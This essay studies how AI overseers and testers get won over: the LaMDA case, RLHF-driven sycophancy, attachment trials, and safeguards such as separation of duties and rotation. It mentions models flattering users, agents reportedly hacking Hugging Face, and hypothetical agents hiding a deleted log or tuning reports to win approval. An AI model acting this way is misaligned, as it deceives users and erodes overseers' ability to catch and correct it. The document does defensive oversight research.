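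When Nitasha Tiku, the Post's reporter, asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it said no and called itself a "dialog agent". Lemoine said it had told her what she wanted to hear because she had never treated it like a person. He may well have been right, but his explanation also undermines his own evidence. If LaMDA fitted its answers to the user, its claims to Lemoine that it was a person are no better evidence than its denial to Tiku, because he did treat it as one.

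On this reading, Lemoine was won over by something close to sycophancy. He talked to LaMDA for months, adopted one of its stated wishes as his own policy, and finally asked colleagues to take care of it. Agüera y Arcas, also at Google, felt the attraction too. He wrote in The Economist that same week that when he talked to LaMDA, "I felt the ground shift under my feet", but he had already helped to reject Lemoine's claims. Hundreds of other Google researchers and engineers had also talked to LaMDA and disagreed with Lemoine, according to the New York Times, as cited by Popular Science. Talking to LaMDA was evidently not enough to persuade most people, although few of them may have talked to it for as long as Lemoine did or about the same things.

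### What Lemoine already believed

Lemoine may instead have been ready to believe in LaMDA before he first talked to it. He grew up in a conservative Christian family in Louisiana, became a mystic Christian priest and studied the occult. YES! Magazine's *How Do We Meet the AI Moment?* (2023) describes him as a conscientious objector who chose military prison over continuing to support the war in Iraq. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped to lead Google's work on AI ethics, used to introduce him to new staff as "Google's conscience", but when she read a short version of his document, she saw only a computer program. A person with this history might risk his job for a being he thought his employer was wronging, even if he had known it only briefly.

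His later views give this reading some support. In early 2023 he wrote that Microsoft's Bing chatbot might be sentient, although he had not yet tested it and was relying on other users' posts (Fortune, 2023). He can hardly have been attached to a chatbot he had never used, but his months with LaMDA may have given him a general belief that he then applied to Bing.

Lemoine said that he first concluded, as a priest, that LaMDA was a person, and then tried to prove it with experiments. "I know a person when I talk to it," he told Tiku. According to Theos (2022), he argued that there could be no scientific evidence either way because sentience has no accepted scientific definition. In a post quoted by AI and Faith, he also accused Google's executives of rejecting LaMDA's claims on faith. He had a point about the definition, and an executive who says that nothing could change her mind is not being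 scientific. But the lack of a definition is no reason to believe that LaMDA was sentient. Someone who tests a conclusion they have already reached is also likely to ask leading questions.

Dated records could help distinguish between these explanations. If Lemoine's earlier beliefs were the main cause, his messages from before the autumn of 2021 should show that he already thought a program could be a person, and he should have treated LaMDA as one from their first conversations. If LaMDA won him over, his questions and descriptions should change over the months, and his bias reports might become gentler. A company could also study this directly by asking new testers for their views, randomly assigning some to long conversations with a model and others to reading transcripts, and then asking them again.

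The most likely explanation is a mixture of the two. Lemoine's beliefs help explain why he reached this conclusion when hundreds of others did not, but they do not explain why he began asking for consent, an idea he said came from LaMDA.

### His powers compared with those of guards and handlers

Lemoine had less power to help LaMDA than Gene Palmer, who could walk a prisoner past a metal detector, or James J. Smith, who decided much of what FBI headquarters heard about Katrina Leung. Lemoine used a chat window and an account that Google could switch off. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that he could copy LaMDA, change its training or decide whether to release it. Google also did not depend on him for its knowledge of LaMDA, whereas Smith was eventually the only person who knew all of Leung's case.

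Lemoine spoke up for LaMDA, found it a lawyer, published its conversations and let a reporter talk to it. This caused trouble for Google but changed little for LaMDA. He might have helped it more by quietly leaving an offensive reply out of a bias report, but there is no public evidence that he did. A tester whose findings feed into a release decision could help a model much more by leaving out such replies.

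Lemoine was also far more open than Joyce Mitchell, Palmer or Smith, who all hid what they were doing. When he took his concern to senior managers in April 2022, he was still doing his job. Asking LaMDA for permission was at most a boundary crossing, because it never refused and so he didn't lose any tests. He came closer to being won over when he broke confidentiality on its behalf. Even then he probably saw himself as a whistleblower, and some of his complaints were about how Google treated religious employees, not about LaMDA.

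### Whether a sympathetic overseer might be right

Lemoine's evidence was poor, but a future tester might have better evidence and be right. The people who spend the most time with a model may be the first to notice something that matters morally. If a company treats every tester who reaches Lemoine's conclusion as compromised, it can never learn the truth from them. Sympathy was justified, for example, at Ashworth Hospital, where a 1992 inquiry condemned the harsh treatment of patients. A nurse who had taken the patients' side would have seen the hospital more clearly than her managers did.

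This is a good reason not to count sympathy itself as a failure, but a much weaker reason to bend the rules. Prisoners plainly deserve moral consideration, and prisons still search their cells, because a being whose interests matter can still be dangerous. A tester who thinks a model can suffer has grounds to ask for a painful-looking test to stop, but not to hide what the test found, since other people may be harmed by a risk they were never told about.

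If a model could suffer and its company refused to listen, obeying the company's rules might be wrong, as it would be for a nurse who witnessed abuse. But a tester has mostly the model's own words, which depend heavily on its training, while a nurse can see injuries and compare the patient's account with other evidence.

### The debate in late 2026

Researchers have not settled whether any AI is conscious, but many now take the question more seriously than Google did in 2022. In September 2026, nearly 300 philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers met in Berkeley for a conference on AI consciousness and welfare. Ford (2026), in *What should AI be to us?*, reports that in an informal poll nobody there denied that current systems might have experiences. The attendees were not a representative sample of experts. Ford noticed that they talked less than the year before about how to measure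 consciousness and more about what AI should be to people, such as a tool, a servant, a child or a successor. She also cites recent studies suggesting that language models can access and use some of their own "thoughts", though this would not show that they feel anything.

Anthropic treats the matter as open. In its constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training, the company says it is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests count morally. Mustafa Suleyman (2026), who runs Microsoft's AI division, objects to this in *A warning about 'model welfare'*. He argues that AI systems feel nothing, and that one trained to think it may be conscious could come to expect rights and become impossible to control. The evidence does not support his certainty that they feel nothing. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, are more careful. They think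 the way current systems are built makes them unlikely to be conscious, but they do not rule out artificial consciousness. They still argue that giving these systems the status of persons would be disastrous.

Training of this kind also limits what a tester can learn by talking to a model. When Claude expresses uncertainty about its moral status, it may be reflecting what Anthropic wrote. A company could also train a model to deny having feelings, and the denial would be just as poor evidence of whether it has them.

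A related dispute began on 29 August 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account of how OpenAI's agents had hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Patel called groups of agents "civilizations" and described them as having feelings and desires. The consciousness researcher Anil Seth called this language "dangerously misleading". *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reports that other critics thought it shifted blame from OpenAI to its software, or encouraged the public to give AI a moral standing it had not earned.

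AI company staff disagreed about whether to describe models in human terms. At Google DeepMind, Atoosa Kasirzadeh wanted researchers to drop terms such as "self-sacrificing", while the philosopher Henry Shevlin warned that thinking of agents as mere tools makes them seem more passive and stupid than they are. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the technology a tool, while one of his researchers defended human terms. Anthropic's staff seemed more united in using them. Hurley does not describe any of these people breaking a rule for a model's sake, so they are not later cases like Lemoine's.

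Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, defends human terms on practical grounds, because they help people predict what agents will do. People say that Amazon "wants" something without believing that the company has feelings. The linguist Emily Bender, who criticised the belief in LaMDA's mind in 2022, takes the opposite view. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend describing what people build and use a system to do. In September the Associated Press reminded journalists that AI systems do not think or feel. Landymore (2026), in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown Because the Associated Press Stylebook Clarifies*, describes the angry reaction from AI enthusiasts.

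Goedecke and Shevlin's argument has some merit when applied to overseers. A tester who expects agents to cooperate, argue or deceive may design better tests than one who expects something like a calculator. The words she uses to describe a model are therefore a poor sign of whether she has been won over. It would be more worrying if she began to excuse bad results because of what she thought the model felt.

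### Raising a concern without acting on it alone

Google examined Lemoine's claims, but its own executives rejected them, and he then went to outsiders on his own. A company could give such a concern a better hearing without giving the tester more power over the model.

Suppose a tester comes to believe that certain tests distress a model. She writes down her reasons and attaches the full conversations, including those that point the other way. A small panel with no part in the release decision then asks someone who has never worked with the model to repeat the conversations, first with neutral questions and then with questions that invite the opposite answer. This is a more systematic version of what happened when Tiku talked to LaMDA. The panel should include people from outside the company, because the company has a financial reason to find that its product has no interests of its own.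 The panel should also answer in writing by a fixed date and explain what would change its mind.

While she waits, the tester could ask to be excused from tests she objects to on moral grounds, and a colleague would run them instead. She would still report everything she had already found. The panel could pause a test or change how staff carry it out, but neither she nor any single member of the panel could alter results, widen the model's access or give its files to anyone. Under this separation of duties, no one person can both decide on a risky step and carry it out. If the panel turned her down, she could appeal to the board or to an outside body the company had named in advance, without risking her job.

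Such a process would not have satisfied Lemoine if he had already reached his conclusion as a priest, but it would have tested his claim more fairly. It would also work the same way for a tester who turned out to be right.

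## Studies of people in long contact with an AI

Blake Lemoine's months with LaMDA are a single case, and he may have been unusual. Researchers have since run trials in which hundreds or thousands of people talked to a chatbot for several weeks. The participants were ordinary users who did not oversee the chatbot, so the trials can show whether attachment grows with contact, but not whether attachment makes an overseer lenient.

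### How training on approval produces flattery

An AI can win people over without any plan to, because of how developers train it. In a common method, people compare pairs of a chatbot's answers and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters in Anthropic's own training data were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs. They also found that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful.

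Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55 times out of 100 when two answers are otherwise equally good. In the usual mathematical model of such comparisons, the agreeing answer gets a reward higher by the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. In theory, training multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(0.2/β), where β is a setting that limits how far the chatbot may move from its starting point. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about sevenfold, and a chatbot that used to agree half the time would agree about 88% of the time.

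*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a correction to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer would look for a version of the chatbot that is as close as possible to the fully trained one without agreeing with users more than the chatbot did before RLHF.

OpenAI released a clear example of a sycophantic model on 25 April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation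 that the changes had weakened its main reward signal.

Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that the model was slightly "off". According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and good ratings from users persuaded the company to go ahead. The model had pleased its users without winning over these testers, but the testers' vague unease was easy to overrule because the company had numbers showing the users' approval.

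*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. By the end of one that lasted three weeks, users of a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their interactions with real people. When participants could choose between styles of AI, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, even though they did not value its advice more.

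The same thing could happen at work. A tester whose colleagues keep questioning her conclusions might prefer to discuss them with a model that agrees with her. But the studies were about personal life and did not test whether people also side with a sycophantic model against their colleagues.

### Trials lasting several weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an early large trial by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. A weekly questionnaire measured emotional dependence, including distress at being apart from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it, on a scale of 1 to 5.

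Average dependence was 1.45 after the first week and showed no detectable change after that, with an estimated slope of −0.01 points a week. The trial did not measure dependence any earlier, so it could have missed an attachment that formed within days. It also had no group that went without a chatbot.

People who used the chatbot more each day were more dependent on it at the end of the study, by about 0.1 points for each standard deviation of daily use. Fang and colleagues did not control how long people talked, so heavy use may have caused dependence, or dependent people may have talked for longer. Among heavy users, those who discussed impersonal topics were more dependent than those who chose their topics freely, so talking mainly about work may not protect a tester from becoming attached.

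An average near the bottom of the scale can also hide a few people who are strongly attached, and one such person among a company's testers would be enough to cause a problem. For a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to classify more than 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey replies. Most users they sampled were fairly neutral or focused on a task, while a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

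A larger trial did find that attachment grew, at least in one sense. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the same model, adjusting its manner in measured steps by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own. Participants talked about either personal matters or British politics.

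| Measure, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found the warm versions | Fell 0.17 points per session |
| How engaging people found the cold versions | Rose 0.19 points per session |
| How helpful people found warm versions compared with cold ones | No clear change |
| Sadness when the conversations ended | Rose 1.92 points per week |
| Feeling that the AI understood them | Fell 1.70 points per week |
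| Whether the AI was more like a friend or a tool | Settled after the first week |

People came to miss the AI more while feeling less understood by it. Their sadness was about 6 points higher with warm versions than with cold ones, and it rose faster. But most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect the approaching end more than a steadily deepening bond. This may also be why Fang and colleagues found no growth, although the two trials used different questions and different models.

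At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once, a month earlier. Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the two groups at random, but the gap suggests the goodbyes were more than ordinary politeness.

About 45% of participants came to like the AI more and miss it more, while 23% came to miss it more but like it less. Kirk and colleagues see the second pattern as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who got a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, one extra person developed this pattern.

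Participants did not rate the warm versions as more helpful than the cold ones. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that people can enjoy an AI's company without overrating its work. But nobody asked the participants to look for faults, and a tester who rates a model's helpfulness fairly could still excuse its faults.

Participants' beliefs about AI in general did change. After a month, people with the warm versions scored about 5 points higher than people with the cold ones on questions about whether AI is conscious and can feel pleasure or pain. A single conversation had no clear effect. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious, but the result matters for oversight because an overseer who thinks a model can suffer has a reason to protect it. The researchers produced the shift by changing the model's manner, and that manner is not evidence about whether the model feels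 anything.

The effects on attachment peaked with a moderately warm version of the model, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that warmth had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the trial model's default warmth to that of the version with the strongest effect, though newer models may be different.

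Over a longer period, people may come to depend on AI without growing fonder of it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their average score for dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20, while both their positive and their negative attitudes to AI weakened. The study had no comparison group, and AI improved a great deal in that time. Still, the pattern looks more like habit than growing affection, which in an overseer would be more likely to lead to complacency than to a change of loyalty.

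### When a familiar model changes or disappears

Some people discover how attached they are to a model only when a company takes it away. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Users protested again when OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, according to the company, only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, though that was still hundreds of thousands of people.

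Attachment can be stronger when a product is designed for companionship. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that active users of Replika, a companion app, felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend. De Freitas and his team later compared what people wrote on Reddit in the 30 days before and after each of two updates: the launch of GPT-5 and a February 2023 change that abruptly removed erotic role play from Replika. Boles (2026) describes the results for Harvard's news service in *Chatbot attachment issues*.

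Across 54,861 posts, the share with a negative tone rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope", which are not diagnoses. The figures do not show how many users were upset, because people who post on such forums are likely to be heavy users, and contented users have less reason to write after an update.

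Psychologists usually reserve "attachment" for a relationship in which someone turns to a particular person for comfort when distressed and feels safer because that person is there. People can be sad about a discontinued model without being attached to it in this sense. But an overseer doesn't need to be this attached to bend the rules. At Clinton prison, Gene Palmer seems to have done so for paintings, information and a quiet working life.

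Some users also come to see the company as the AI's opponent. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a forum post summarising a paper from the MIT Media Lab, says that many members of AI-companion communities think of the companion as separate from the company and the software that run it. They can then believe that their companion still exists but the company has trapped or censored it. A tester who thought this way would see a new safety restriction as harm done to the model. Prisoners try to create a similar division during a set-up by encouraging an officer to think in terms of "we" and "they". The companion users seem to have come to think this way without anyone encouraging them, though people who join such communities are probably more attached to their companions than most users.

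### Checking the work of an AI "employee"

Some companies now give AI agents names and job titles. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether this changes how carefully people check an agent's work. They surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, of whom 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its staff or workflow charts. In an experiment, 813 of these managers then had 20 minutes to find errors in up to five budgets or job descriptions. All groups checked the same documents, but the researchers randomly told each manager that the author was an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

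In the full sample, the label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes, but it did among managers whose employers put AI agents on their organisation charts. When these managers thought the author was ALEX-3 and not a tool, their accuracy score, which reflects both missed errors and false alarms, fell by about 7 points from an average of 44 out of 100, or roughly 16%. They also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. Half of those who thought a tool had written the documents asked for a further review. With ALEX-3, the share was about 22 percentage points higher, even though needless requests were penalised. Calling the author a human employee did not lower accuracy in this way.

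This subgroup was small. If it made up 23% of the experiment too, it had about 190 managers, or some 60 for each label. The companies had also chosen whether to put AI on their charts, and those that did were larger and more often in technology. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI could not explain the pattern. The result is worth testing again, but it does not show that managers in general check less when an AI has a job title.

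Some summaries leave out this distinction. BCG, the consulting firm where most of the researchers work, says in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) that managers found 18% fewer errors, but does not mention that the effect was confined to a subgroup. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass states this limit clearly.

Even if the effect is real, these managers had not been won over. They had one short session and never talked with ALEX-3. In Dunham's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (2026), Wiles says that the managers did not necessarily think the work was good and that their attitude was more like "it's already not my job". Their requests for a second reviewer fit this explanation, since an overseer who wanted to protect ALEX-3 would have been unlikely to ask someone else to look for its mistakes.

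### How overseeing an agent can wear down skill and attention

Working with AI agents for a long time may also weaken the abilities an overseer needs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, based on earlier research rather than a new experiment. Margaret Mitchell is the former Google researcher who read Lemoine's document about LaMDA and saw only a computer program.

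In their account, an agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and its overseer has to approve so many steps that she stops reading each one closely. Because the agent does most of the task, she also gets less practice and gradually loses the knowledge she needs to spot mistakes. She loses track of what the agent is doing too, so when something goes wrong she has to take over work she no longer follows. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation", because operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as the machine does more by itself.

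Worn-down overseers could then make the agent harder to oversee. Suppose a company counts approvals as a sign of good work and trains its agent on them. A tired overseer is more likely to approve a confident, simple summary than a long one that lists every doubt, so the agent learns to write confident, simple summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings had a similar effect on GPT-4o. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that this loop could happen but do not show that it has.

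The evidence for a loss of skill is uneven. Some of it comes from older kinds of automation, from people writing essays with AI or from programmers' accounts of their own boredom. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, and reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show how much skill overseers lose or how quickly. Practice may also improve some habits, since experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent interrupt it more often than beginners.

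None of this involves a change of loyalty. Rest and regular work without the AI could help an overseer who is tired or out of practice, but would do little for one who has been won over.

### A study of professional overseers

Some of these studies measured attachment to an AI in people who did not oversee it, and others measured how people with no long relationship with an AI checked its work. None followed professional overseers for months to see whether they became more lenient towards the model they supervised. Several AI companies and outside evaluators could run such a study together.

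Researchers might recruit 200 testers and randomly assign them to two groups. For six months, one group would work with a single model, while the other would change models every month. Before the study and at the end of each month, every tester would review a set of recorded agent sessions. Forty of the sessions would contain a planted fault, such as an agent deleting a log and leaving this out of its report. Others would contain no fault, so testers could not do well by objecting to everything.

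The researchers would randomly label each session as the work of either the model the tester currently works with or a model she has never used. The faults would then be equally serious, on average, under both labels. Testers would record separately whether they saw a fault, how serious it was and what the company should do about it. This would help to show what had changed in a tester who let more faults through.

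| What has happened to the tester | Faults she notices | How she judges the faults she notices |
|---|---|---|
| She has lost skill or is tired | Fewer under both labels | Much as before |
| She has become complacent about her own model | Fewer under her own model's label | Much as before |
| Her own model has won her over | Possibly as many as before | More mildly under her own model's label |

A milder judgement could also be correct, because a tester who knows a model well may have good reason to think a lapse is harmless. Independent experts would therefore have to agree beforehand that each planted fault is serious in any model. Testers might also recognise a model by its style and ignore the label. The researchers could rewrite the sessions in a uniform style and ask testers afterwards which model they thought had produced each one.

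The study would need many testers. Suppose they normally report 70% of the planted faults, and the label affects some testers moderately more than others. With 100 testers in each group, the researchers could reliably detect a difference of about seven percentage points between the groups in how much the label changes their reporting. With 30 in each group, the difference would have to be about 13 points to be reliably detected. A single company may not have enough testers, which is a good reason to include several companies.

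The researchers could also test whether attachment makes testers more lenient. They could give half the testers in each group a model with a plainer manner, as Kirk and colleagues did, and ask everyone each month how much they would miss their model. If testers with the warmer model became more attached and more lenient, attachment would be a likely explanation. If they became more attached but judged faults as strictly as before, companies would have less reason to worry about testers growing fond of a model.

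Outside researchers would struggle to do this alone. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that a team at Carnegie Mellon University is using court documents and simulated users to study how attachment develops, partly because people's conversations with chatbots are private. AI companies, however, can record their own testers' sessions, and could measure whether a tester spends less time on each review or disagrees with the model less often, two of the signs that Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking.

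Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance. The researchers should keep individual results from the testers' managers, get the testers' consent in advance to some false labels, and keep the exercise out of real release decisions. Testers who know that some faults are planted will probably be more careful than usual, so the study might underestimate how lenient they are in ordinary work.

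The monthly results would also show when any leniency begins. American nuclear regulators changed the time limit for resident inspectors four times without measuring this. If testers stayed strict for three months and then began to excuse their own model, a company would have some evidence for moving them after three months.

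## Safeguards AI companies could adopt for their overseers

An AI company has far more control over a model than a prison has over a prisoner. It can record every conversation in full, so a supervisor can go back months later and read the first exchange in which a tester let something pass. The FBI had no such record of James J. Smith's private meetings with Katrina Leung and had to rely largely on his notes. The company can also switch off a model's memory between sessions, so the model cannot build on earlier favours as a prisoner can. The tester's fondness for the model can still grow, though, because she remembers the earlier sessions.

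Replacing a model ends an overseer's contact with it more completely than moving a prisoner to another wing ends a guard's contact with him. But the next version usually comes from the same company and may have much the same manner. A tester who liked the old version may transfer her loyalty to the new one, as Blake Lemoine seems to have extended his view of LaMDA to a chatbot he had never used.

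A model is in some ways harder to supervise than a prisoner. Richard Matt could befriend only a few of the staff at Clinton prison, while one model can talk to all its overseers and their managers at once. AI company staff also rely on the model for their own work, much as prison guards in the 1950s relied on prisoners to help with counts. A tester may well use a model to write her code and draft her findings about that same model.

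Outside evaluators have this problem too. METR takes no money from AI companies, but they give it a large amount of free access to their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Losing that access would slow an evaluator's work, so evaluators have a reason to stay on good terms with the company even if they feel nothing for the model.

Recordings are also less useful than they sound, because companies have far more of them than people can read. A company that uses a model to sort through them should at least use a different model from the one under review.

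### What screening can catch

Companies could borrow from personnel security, the work of protecting an organisation from its own staff. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, divides this work into measures taken before an organisation trusts someone, such as vetting, and measures taken afterwards, such as continued monitoring and support. Both depend on foundations such as good governance. The commentary applies this division to AI systems that might betray an organisation, but the division comes from experience with people and suits overseers equally well.

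Before appointing an overseer, a company can check whether they own its shares or have a close friend on the team that built the model. These checks are easy and worth doing, but it is much harder to predict who will be won over. Smith had been an agent for 12 years when he began to handle Leung, and William Cleveland, who also had an affair with her, had an excellent reputation. A company could ask applicants whether they think an AI might be conscious, which would probably have identified Lemoine. But rejecting everyone who said yes would also exclude many serious researchers, including some of the people most likely to notice if a model did have interests that mattered.

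Most of the protection therefore has to come after an overseer is appointed. RUSI warns that many personnel security practices have little solid evidence behind them, and that specialists struggle to identify valid early signs that someone will betray an organisation's trust. The human cases seem to have a similar weakness, since they show in detail how safeguards failed but rarely show whether better ones would have worked.

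### A second overseer

Suppose a tester decides that a model did no harm when it deleted a log. A second overseer could read the original record and write down his own opinion before hearing hers. If they disagreed, a third person would decide. Reading everything twice would nearly double the work, so the company could reserve this for the most important decisions, such as dropping a test or lowering the severity of a finding.

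The Leung case is the best argument for a second overseer, although the inspector general's view that one would probably have helped is a hindsight judgement about one case. Having several overseers did not prevent the problem on Lawrence Ward at Ashworth Hospital, where professionals watching the same patients gradually let their standards slip together.

A second overseer helps less if both are likely to fail at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 5% chance of being won over in a given year. If the two chances are independent, there is a 0.25% chance that both are won over that year. If the second follows the first half the time, the chance rises to 2.5%.

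| | Independent chances | Second follows the first half the time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both won over | 0.25% of years | 2.5% of years |
| At least one won over | 9.75% of years | 7.5% of years |

If each overseer has a 5% chance per year of being won over by the AI, and the check fails only when everyone overseeing it is won over, then adding a second overseer makes failure 20 times less likely, provided the two chances are independent. If they are linked, so that the second overseer has a 50% chance of being won over when the first is, adding the second only halves the risk. A company with 40 such pairs would expect both overseers in a pair to be won over about once every ten years in the first case and once a year in the second.

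The second overseer might follow the first because they are friends, but both can also be won over without influencing each other or even meeting. Suppose that in one year out of ten the company releases an unusually charming model that wins over half of its overseers, and that nobody is won over in the other nine years. Each overseer still has a 5% chance of being won over in an average year. But both are won over in a quarter of the bad years, or 2.5% of all years, which is the same result as before. Overseers at a company may all talk to the same model, and often use it for other work too, so independence is a poor assumption.

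Nobody knows the real percentages, but the example suggests that a company should choose a second overseer more for their distance from the model than for their seniority. The second overseer could read transcripts without talking to the model, use another company's model for their own work and report to a different manager. Someone from outside the company would be better still. Even then, the two overseers would share some influences, because reading transcripts can also win a person over.

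### Separation of duties

A second overseer can make matters worse if either person can take a risky step alone. In the example, the chance that at least one of the two is won over is 7.5% or 9.75%, compared with 5% for a single overseer. The company therefore also needs separation of duties, so that such a step requires both of them.

The tester who talks to the model would report what she finds, while other people decide whether to release the model. Engineers who do neither job would control what the model can access. The system would copy every test record to a store that the tester cannot edit, and the people deciding on release could open it without asking her. The model under test should have no part in any of these jobs.

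The human cases give fairly good support for limiting each overseer's powers. Gene Palmer, a prison guard, could both walk a prisoner past the metal detector and deliver a packet to his cell. James Smith, an FBI agent, ran the informant Katrina Leung, wrote the evaluations of her and eventually headed the squad that investigated Chinese spying. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had little power over LaMDA and did it little good. These cases differ in too many other ways to prove the point, but they fit the rule that a person who is won over can do only as much damage as their powers allow. The same is true of a tester who takes a bribe or makes an honest mistake, so a company doesn't need to find out which problem it has.

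The main drawbacks are delays and decisions made by people who know the model less well. A company under pressure to release a model may also start granting exceptions, as the FBI did when it let Smith pay Leung without a witness. The people with the power to refuse may also stop checking for themselves, as a release panel would if it read only the tester's summary. This happened at Ashworth, where busy finance clerks came to trust an ink stamp that was meant to be an extra check.

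### Rotation

Companies could rotate testers, moving each one to another model, or to work that involves no model, after a fixed time. Rotation has been studied more than any other safeguard here, but the findings are mixed and come from auditors and bankers, who may have been lenient for reasons unrelated to attachment. Part of the benefit may come from people knowing that a successor will soon read their files.

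AI companies would probably lose less knowledge by rotating testers than nuclear regulators lose by rotating inspectors. An inspector may need a year or two to get to know a plant that will run for decades, but a tester's knowledge of a model goes out of date when the next version arrives, often within months. A company could bar anyone from leading the tests of more than two versions in a row, much as one American regulator did with examinations of small banks. New testers would still lack some useful knowledge, because successive versions tend to share faults.

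Evaluators who work with several companies get some of this variety anyway. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An evaluator who sees four models misbehave in similar ways has less reason to make excuses for one of them.

Rotation fails if a tester keeps using her old model all day in her new job. It also fails if the company exempts whoever has the best rapport with the model, as the FBI tended to do for agents and their sources. And if one expert stays while everyone else moves on, the newcomers will depend on that expert, as Smith's changing supervisors came to depend on him.

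### Limits on contact time

AI companies could limit how many hours a tester spends talking with a model. Automated tests can handle much of the routine questioning, and people can judge many results from a transcript.

The evidence for limiting the hours overseers spend with an AI is weak. In American federal prisons, the staff with the most prisoner contact faced the most allegations of sexual abuse, but they also had the most opportunity to commit it. Trials with chatbots have produced conflicting results on whether attachment grows over several weeks, and none measured whether attached people become lenient. This evidence doesn't show whether the limit should be five hours a week or thirty.

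Limiting testers' time with a model would cause them to miss some faults, because some only show up in long conversations and a tester with an hour left might put off following up a strange answer. The limit would also do little to keep testers from being won over if they spent their evenings using the same model to fix their code.

A narrower rule would be easier to defend. Testers could talk to a model for as long as the test requires, but use a different tool for their daily work and never let the model help write its own assessment. That would reduce their dependence on the model without making the tests worse. But testers may ignore the rule when the forbidden tool is the best one available. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI contractors were reportedly fired for using AI to train ChatGPT* says that some people hired to help train a model had used AI to do the work. Another proposal is for companies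 to appoint dedicated "model whisperers". Their close knowledge of a model would make it more important that someone else decides whether to release it.

### Regular supervision by an outsider

Like a therapist in clinical supervision, a tester could meet every two weeks with a supervisor who has no contact with the model. They might talk about a finding she decided not to report, or why she reran a test after the model did badly. The supervisor would help her think and would not set her pay.

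Nobody has shown that clinical supervision keeps therapists from becoming too close to patients. An AI company that supervised its testers in a similar way would have an advantage, because a supervisor could pick a recorded session at random and ask about it, whereas therapists usually choose what to tell their supervisors.

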